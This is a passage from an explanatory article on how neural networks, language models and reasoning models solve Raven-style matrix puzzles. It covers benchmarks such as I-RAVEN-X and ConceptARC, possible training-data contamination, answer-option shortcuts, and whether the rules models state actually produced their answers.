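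That network, however, has a separate part for each attribute. If the training data has no size progressions, the part that handles size cannot learn from colour progressions. Learn-VRF uses the same progression formula for every attribute, so the formula transfers almost automatically. The comparison shows that sharing rules between attributes helps, but not that a network can discover that it should share them.

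Readable rules also let researchers predict failures. When the position of shapes follows a progression or arithmetic rule, I-RAVEN uses logical operations that sums and differences can't express. These rules appear in 23.9% of the puzzles with a 2×2 grid. Hersche and colleagues therefore expected Learn-VRF to score at most 76.1% on them, and it scored 73.5%. On the 3×3 grid, it scored 50.9% against an expected limit of 73.3%, so something besides the missing operations must also cause errors there.

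### Networks without a rule variable

Most networks that solve these puzzles, including WReN, SCL and transformers, have no component that holds only the rule. Information about the rule may be spread over thousands of numbers that also describe the shapes. Researchers have to find the rule and separate it from the other information before they can change it.

Researchers could start with pairs of puzzles that differ as little as possible. If the 5 at the end of the worked puzzle's middle row becomes a 7, the first two rows are 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 7. The rule for size is now addition, and the answer changes from 4 to 5. Since the other seven context panels are identical, the network's internal vectors for the two puzzles should differ mostly because of the changed panel and the changed rule. Researchers could copy parts of the second puzzle's vectors into the first puzzle's and look for a part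 that makes the network answer 5.

Copying too much would make the test trivial, as in CLAP. If researchers replaced every vector in a late layer, the network would give the second puzzle's answer whether or not it had inferred a rule. To avoid this, they would need to insert the same piece into puzzles with other bottom rows. In a progression puzzle whose bottom row begins 4, 5, a piece that represents addition should change the answer from 6 to 9, while a piece that stores the second puzzle's answer would change it to 5.

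A failed attempt would be hard to interpret. The network might not use the rule, but it might also store a second copy of the rule elsewhere, or the researchers might have changed the wrong layer. A drop in accuracy after damaging the vectors is also weak evidence that the network uses the rule, because removing information about the shapes would lower accuracy too. If the answer changes to the one the new rule predicts across many different puzzles, that is much stronger evidence.

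## Language and reasoning models on matrix puzzles

Researchers trained every network described so far on matrix puzzles or rows from them, and chose the rules in the training set. Developers train a general language model such as GPT-5 on a huge collection of text and images, most of which they keep private. Without further training, the model can attempt a matrix puzzle presented as a picture or a list of numbers, and it can write out a rule as well as an answer.

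This is closer to the position of a person taking Raven's test. But it rules out the held-out split, the main test for induction, because nobody outside OpenAI can remove size progressions from GPT-5's training data and retrain it.

### What the models may have trained on

Some general models have trained on these puzzles. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) lists RAVEN among the datasets in The Cauldron, an open training collection for models that handle images and text. *On Data Synthesis and Post-training for Visual Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that received extra training on 28,000 questions and 28,000 worked solutions imitating RAVEN's seven layouts. The researchers removed the test puzzles from this training data, but the remaining puzzles followed the same rules as the test.

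The evidence about closed models' training data is indirect. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), researchers prompted two OpenAI models for an example of a Raven puzzle. GPT-4 produced a valid one, while GPT-3.5's had no consistent logic. Both models' training data evidently included descriptions of the test, but it is unknown whether it also included the exact test items.

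A model that has memorised a puzzle's answer should fail on a new puzzle generated by the same program. But RAVEN has only four kinds of rule, and many papers describe all of them, so a model could solve new puzzles by trying each familiar rule in turn, without inducing any.

### Matrices written as numbers

*I-RAVEN-X*, published in October 2025, tests language models on new puzzles in text form. If triangles, squares and circles have the values 1, 2 and 3, the worked puzzle looks like this, with type first and size second:

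| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Middle | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Bottom | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | ? |

The answer is (1, 4). The model doesn't have to find the shapes, judge their sizes or work out which properties matter, so an error cannot come from seeing the picture wrongly. I-RAVEN-X uses one shape per panel with three attributes (type, size and colour) and makes four changes to I-RAVEN:

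- **Longer rows:** Each row has ten panels instead of three. A progression still goes up or down by a fixed step, and the arithmetic rule still gives the last value as a sum or difference, but of nine numbers instead of two.
- **Larger values:** Attributes take up to 1,000 values instead of ten. A rise from 496 to 497 follows the same rule as a rise from 2 to 3.
- **Confounders:** Each panel gets up to ten extra attributes with random values. A solver that looks for rules would find none in these attributes and could ignore them.
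- **Uncertain values:** Each value becomes three neighbouring values with probabilities, such as 916 (21%), 917 (53%) and 918 (26%). The true value always has a probability above one half, so a solver can keep the most likely number and recover the original puzzle exactly.

A model that applied the rules should therefore lose little accuracy, apart from errors in longer sums. The longer rows also make some rules easier. In a 3×3 matrix, 2, 3 could continue with 4 or 5, and a solver needs the rows above to choose between them. Nine values of a progression make the next one clear, so a solver can continue the bottom row without comparing it with the others.

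### Errors of arithmetic

The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out many steps of working before they answer. They tested the reasoning models on 500 puzzles from each dataset. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved and the share of arithmetic-rule attributes it got right. The I-RAVEN-X columns cover puzzles with values up to 1,000 and no confounders or uncertainty. The GPT-4 runs date from July to October 2024, and o3-mini is the version from January 2025.

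| Model | I-RAVEN, puzzles | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X, puzzles | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 60.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

The last three rows are reasoning models. Llama-3 solved 74.2% of the I-RAVEN-X puzzles while getting almost no arithmetic right. This is possible because type never follows an arithmetic rule, and size and colour each follow one only a quarter of the time. I-RAVEN-X, like I-RAVEN, uses two values for each attribute across its candidate answers, so a solver that knew every rule except arithmetic could guess between two values when an arithmetic rule applied. It would get size right with probability 3/4 + 1/8, or 7/8, and the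 same for colour, giving an expected score of (7/8)², or 76.6%.

GPT-4 and Llama-3 both scored close to this figure, so they must have applied the other three rules almost without error to values far outside RAVEN's range. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the puzzles, but weaker evidence that they inferred the rules from the matrices, since the rules were probably familiar and a solver can follow two of them by copying or continuing the bottom row.

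The arithmetic scores exaggerate the difference between ordinary and reasoning models. *I-RAVEN-X* reports that average arithmetic accuracy fell from 59.3% on I-RAVEN to 4.4% on I-RAVEN-X for the ordinary models, and from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models (using o3-mini at high effort). But the reasoning models only had to pick a numbered candidate, and a random pick has the right value half the time. The ordinary models evidently had to produce the value, because guessing between two values would not give a score as low as 0.4%. If the reasoning models guessed whenever they had no solution, they solved about 61% of the arithmetic attributes on I-RAVEN and 26% on I-RAVEN-X. By that estimate, they still did better than the ordinary models on I-RAVEN-X but had no clear advantage on I-RAVEN.

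The failures probably also have different causes. GPT-4 and Llama-3 answered in about 21 tokens (pieces of words or numbers), too few to write out any working. They could have recognised the rule but added the nine numbers incorrectly. Researchers could check this by stating the rule in the prompt and asking only for the sum.

When the last value in a row is the sum of the other nine, a reasoning model can write out the addition, and it doesn't need an exact result to choose between two candidate values that are usually far apart. Its errors are therefore more likely to come from not finding the rule than from faulty arithmetic. Unlike a progression, this rule isn't visible in the bottom row alone, so the model has to find it in the rows above.

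### Confounders and uncertain values

The researchers then tested o3-mini, at medium effort, and DeepSeek R1 on puzzles with added noise. The table shows the share of I-RAVEN-X puzzles with values up to 1,000 that each model solved.

| Condition | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten confounders | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

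With ten confounders, R1's arithmetic accuracy fell to 53.6%, near the guessing level, but its overall score almost exactly matched that of the imaginary solver that knows every rule except arithmetic. So the confounders seem to have made arithmetic rules harder to find while barely affecting the others. Uncertain values reduced R1's performance more, to a score of 63.0%, which is too low to be explained by arithmetic errors alone.

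Both models did only slightly better than chance when the researchers combined the two kinds of noise. A solver that kept the most likely values and searched each attribute for a rule would not have this problem. *I-RAVEN-X* suggests that the prompts may have become too complex or that the models cannot reason coherently about many uncertain values.

The length of the prompt is a plausible cause of the failures. The visible panels contain 87 numbers in the plain version and 377 with ten confounders. If the confounders are uncertain too, the combined version has more than 1,100 values, each with a probability. The researchers also counted any response without a readable answer as a choice of the first candidate, so some failures could be unfinished responses. To separate these causes, the researchers could ask the model to rewrite the matrix with only the most likely values, then check that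 copy before asking for the answer.

These results show that the models' procedure is fragile, but they don't show that the models used a shortcut, since a person who understood every rule might also make mistakes with a thousand numbers.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) generated 200 text matrices in which every cell is a string of characters. One rule applies along the rows and another down the columns. For example, the strings in a row might have lengths 3, 5 and 7, while every string in a column starts with a digit. To compare two ways of answering, the researchers had models solve each puzzle once by choosing from eight options and once by writing a string. A program accepted any written string that satisfied the rules for the missing cell.

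| Solver | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Nine people | 43.0% | 44.4% |

The lower scores for writing the answer suggest that Claude and Grok sometimes chose correctly without knowing what the missing string should be. They could have ruled out options that broke one rule without finding the other rule, or used a shortcut in the options. The program makes wrong answers by altering the right one, much as the original RAVEN does, so the right string may be the one that most resembles the others. Haznitrama and colleagues do not report a context-blind test, which would check for this shortcut.

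A second result would fit such a shortcut. When the researchers switched off written reasoning in four models, accuracy rose significantly when the models chose from a set of answers, but did not change consistently when they wrote their own. Haznitrama and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the wrong options disrupt a long chain of reasoning.

The gap doesn't prove either account, because writing an answer is also harder in ways unrelated to the rule. A model may correctly identify that the answer needs five lower-case vowels and still miscount them. With only 200 puzzles, GPT-5's small gap in the other direction could be luck. It could also arise because many strings are correct when the model writes its own answer, while only one of the eight options is. Conditions also differed between the three models, because the researchers had switched off reasoning for Claude and Grok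 in these tests.

### Puzzles as pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models 140 picture puzzles from the original RAVEN, 20 from each layout. Averaged over the layouts, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 49.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 40.0%, GPT-5 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 22.1%. Two Grok models scored 10.0%, slightly below chance. People averaged 84.4% on RAVEN.

The shortcut of counting attributes among the candidates would still work on these puzzles, so scores this low mean that the models did not reliably apply either the rules or the shortcut. Misreading the panels is a likely cause, since both methods depend on reading them correctly. On single shapes, GPT-5 solved five of the 20 picture puzzles, while the older o3-mini solved about nine in ten I-RAVEN puzzles given as numbers.

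Models may also fail for reasons other than perception. Haznitrama and colleagues quote GPT-5's response to one puzzle with a 3×3 grid. The model described a panel with all nine positions filled and proposed a rule for superimposing the panels, but the real pattern was simpler. They also gave the models hints about which patterns to look for, but this did not significantly improve accuracy on pictures or text.

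In *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka had an image editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro, mark its answers in red on 70 RAVEN puzzles. In these runs, from June and July 2026, 16 outputs (22.9%) passed a measure that checks whether the red marks overlap the right option. An output can pass even if it marks other options too, so 22.9% is not the share of puzzles solved. On a logic task with cards, 99% of the outputs passed an overlap measure, but only 49% marked exactly the right cards. Sugiyama and colleagues say that their results do not establish rule induction.

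### Scores for newer models

Newer models do much better on IQ tests with matrix-style puzzles. The website Tracking AI tests models on the public Mensa Norway test and on a set of unpublished questions, whose answers the models are less likely to have trained on. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Memorised answers could explain the 20-point gap, but the two tests may also differ in difficulty.

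ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that by July 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished questions and Claude Fable 5 had scored 130. The versions of GPT-5.6 that received the questions as pictures also scored 136, so earlier models' weakness with pictures may be largely gone. In September, 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026) reported a maximum score of 151 on a Mensa test.

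Private questions make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 had memorised the answers. However, they do not hold out any rules, and a single IQ score does not show whether the answer options contain a shortcut. Researchers would have to run I-RAVEN-X and a context-blind test on these models to find out.

### Comparing the stated rule with the real one

Researchers can also ask the model for its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC. In these puzzles, as in ARC, example grids show a change that the solver must apply to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers and gave both a rule and a finished grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

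In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest. That rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
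| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The comparison with people is rough because people worked from pictures, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. Accuracy on related puzzles has since risen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test in December 2026, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. Those scores measure answers, so they don't show whether newer models state the intended rules more often.

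When the models received pictures, they often stated the right rule but got the grid wrong. The model o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but a correct grid for 29.2%. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% and a correct grid for 5.8%. Many errors came from misreading the size of the grid or the position of an object, so accuracy alone understated how often the models found the rule.

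For matrices, Haznitrama and colleagues quote examples but do not count how often the models' stated rules were right. In one example, the missing string needed five lower-case vowels and four capitals. GPT-5 wrote that it needed six vowels and the same number of capitals as the rest of its row, then answered "aeiOuEsTH", which has six vowels and four capitals. It applied its own rule correctly, so the error was in finding the rule. In another, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the missing string should have eight characters, but its answer had 11. Unless it revised the rule in text that the researchers do not quote, it did not use its stated rule.

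### Whether the rule produced the answer

A correct statement of the rule is evidence that the model can identify it, but the model may have found the answer another way. It could solve the worked puzzle by counting attributes among the candidates, and only then look at the completed matrix and correctly write that size rises by one and that each row contains all three shapes. Such an explanation would be especially easy to write for a model trained on descriptions of RAVEN.

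Beger and colleagues found that the model's stated rule matched the grid it produced in more than 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. This makes it less likely that the models wrote their rules at random, but a rule invented to fit a finished grid would match it too. The models wrote the rule before the grid in their final response, but they had already worked on the puzzle before writing either.

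A stronger test would change the rule in the model's written reasoning and have the model continue from there, much like swapping the rule vector in CRAB. If the answer stayed the same, the written rule probably had little effect. But the model might also have rejected the new rule because it doesn't fit the complete rows, so the test would work better on puzzles where both the old and new rules fit those rows.

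When a model gives the right answer but states a wrong rule, it may have used a shortcut, because the stated rule cannot explain its success. Some of these right answers are lucky guesses. If GPT-5 guessed whenever it could not solve one of the multiple-choice text puzzles, about one in eight of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Luck is less likely to explain a right answer when the model has to produce a whole grid, although a few ConceptARC puzzles have only two plausible outputs. The model may also have used the right rule and described it badly.

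An unintended rule can be a warning sign even when it fits every example. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle in which [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. Doubling every number turns [5, 6] into [10, 12], but so does a rule that doubles the first number and then the second. A list of three numbers would distinguish these rules, because the narrower one does not cover the third number. Researchers could similarly test Claude's rule for the middle colour by giving the colours different code numbers. The right answer would still be the middle colour, but the second-smallest code might belong to a different colour.
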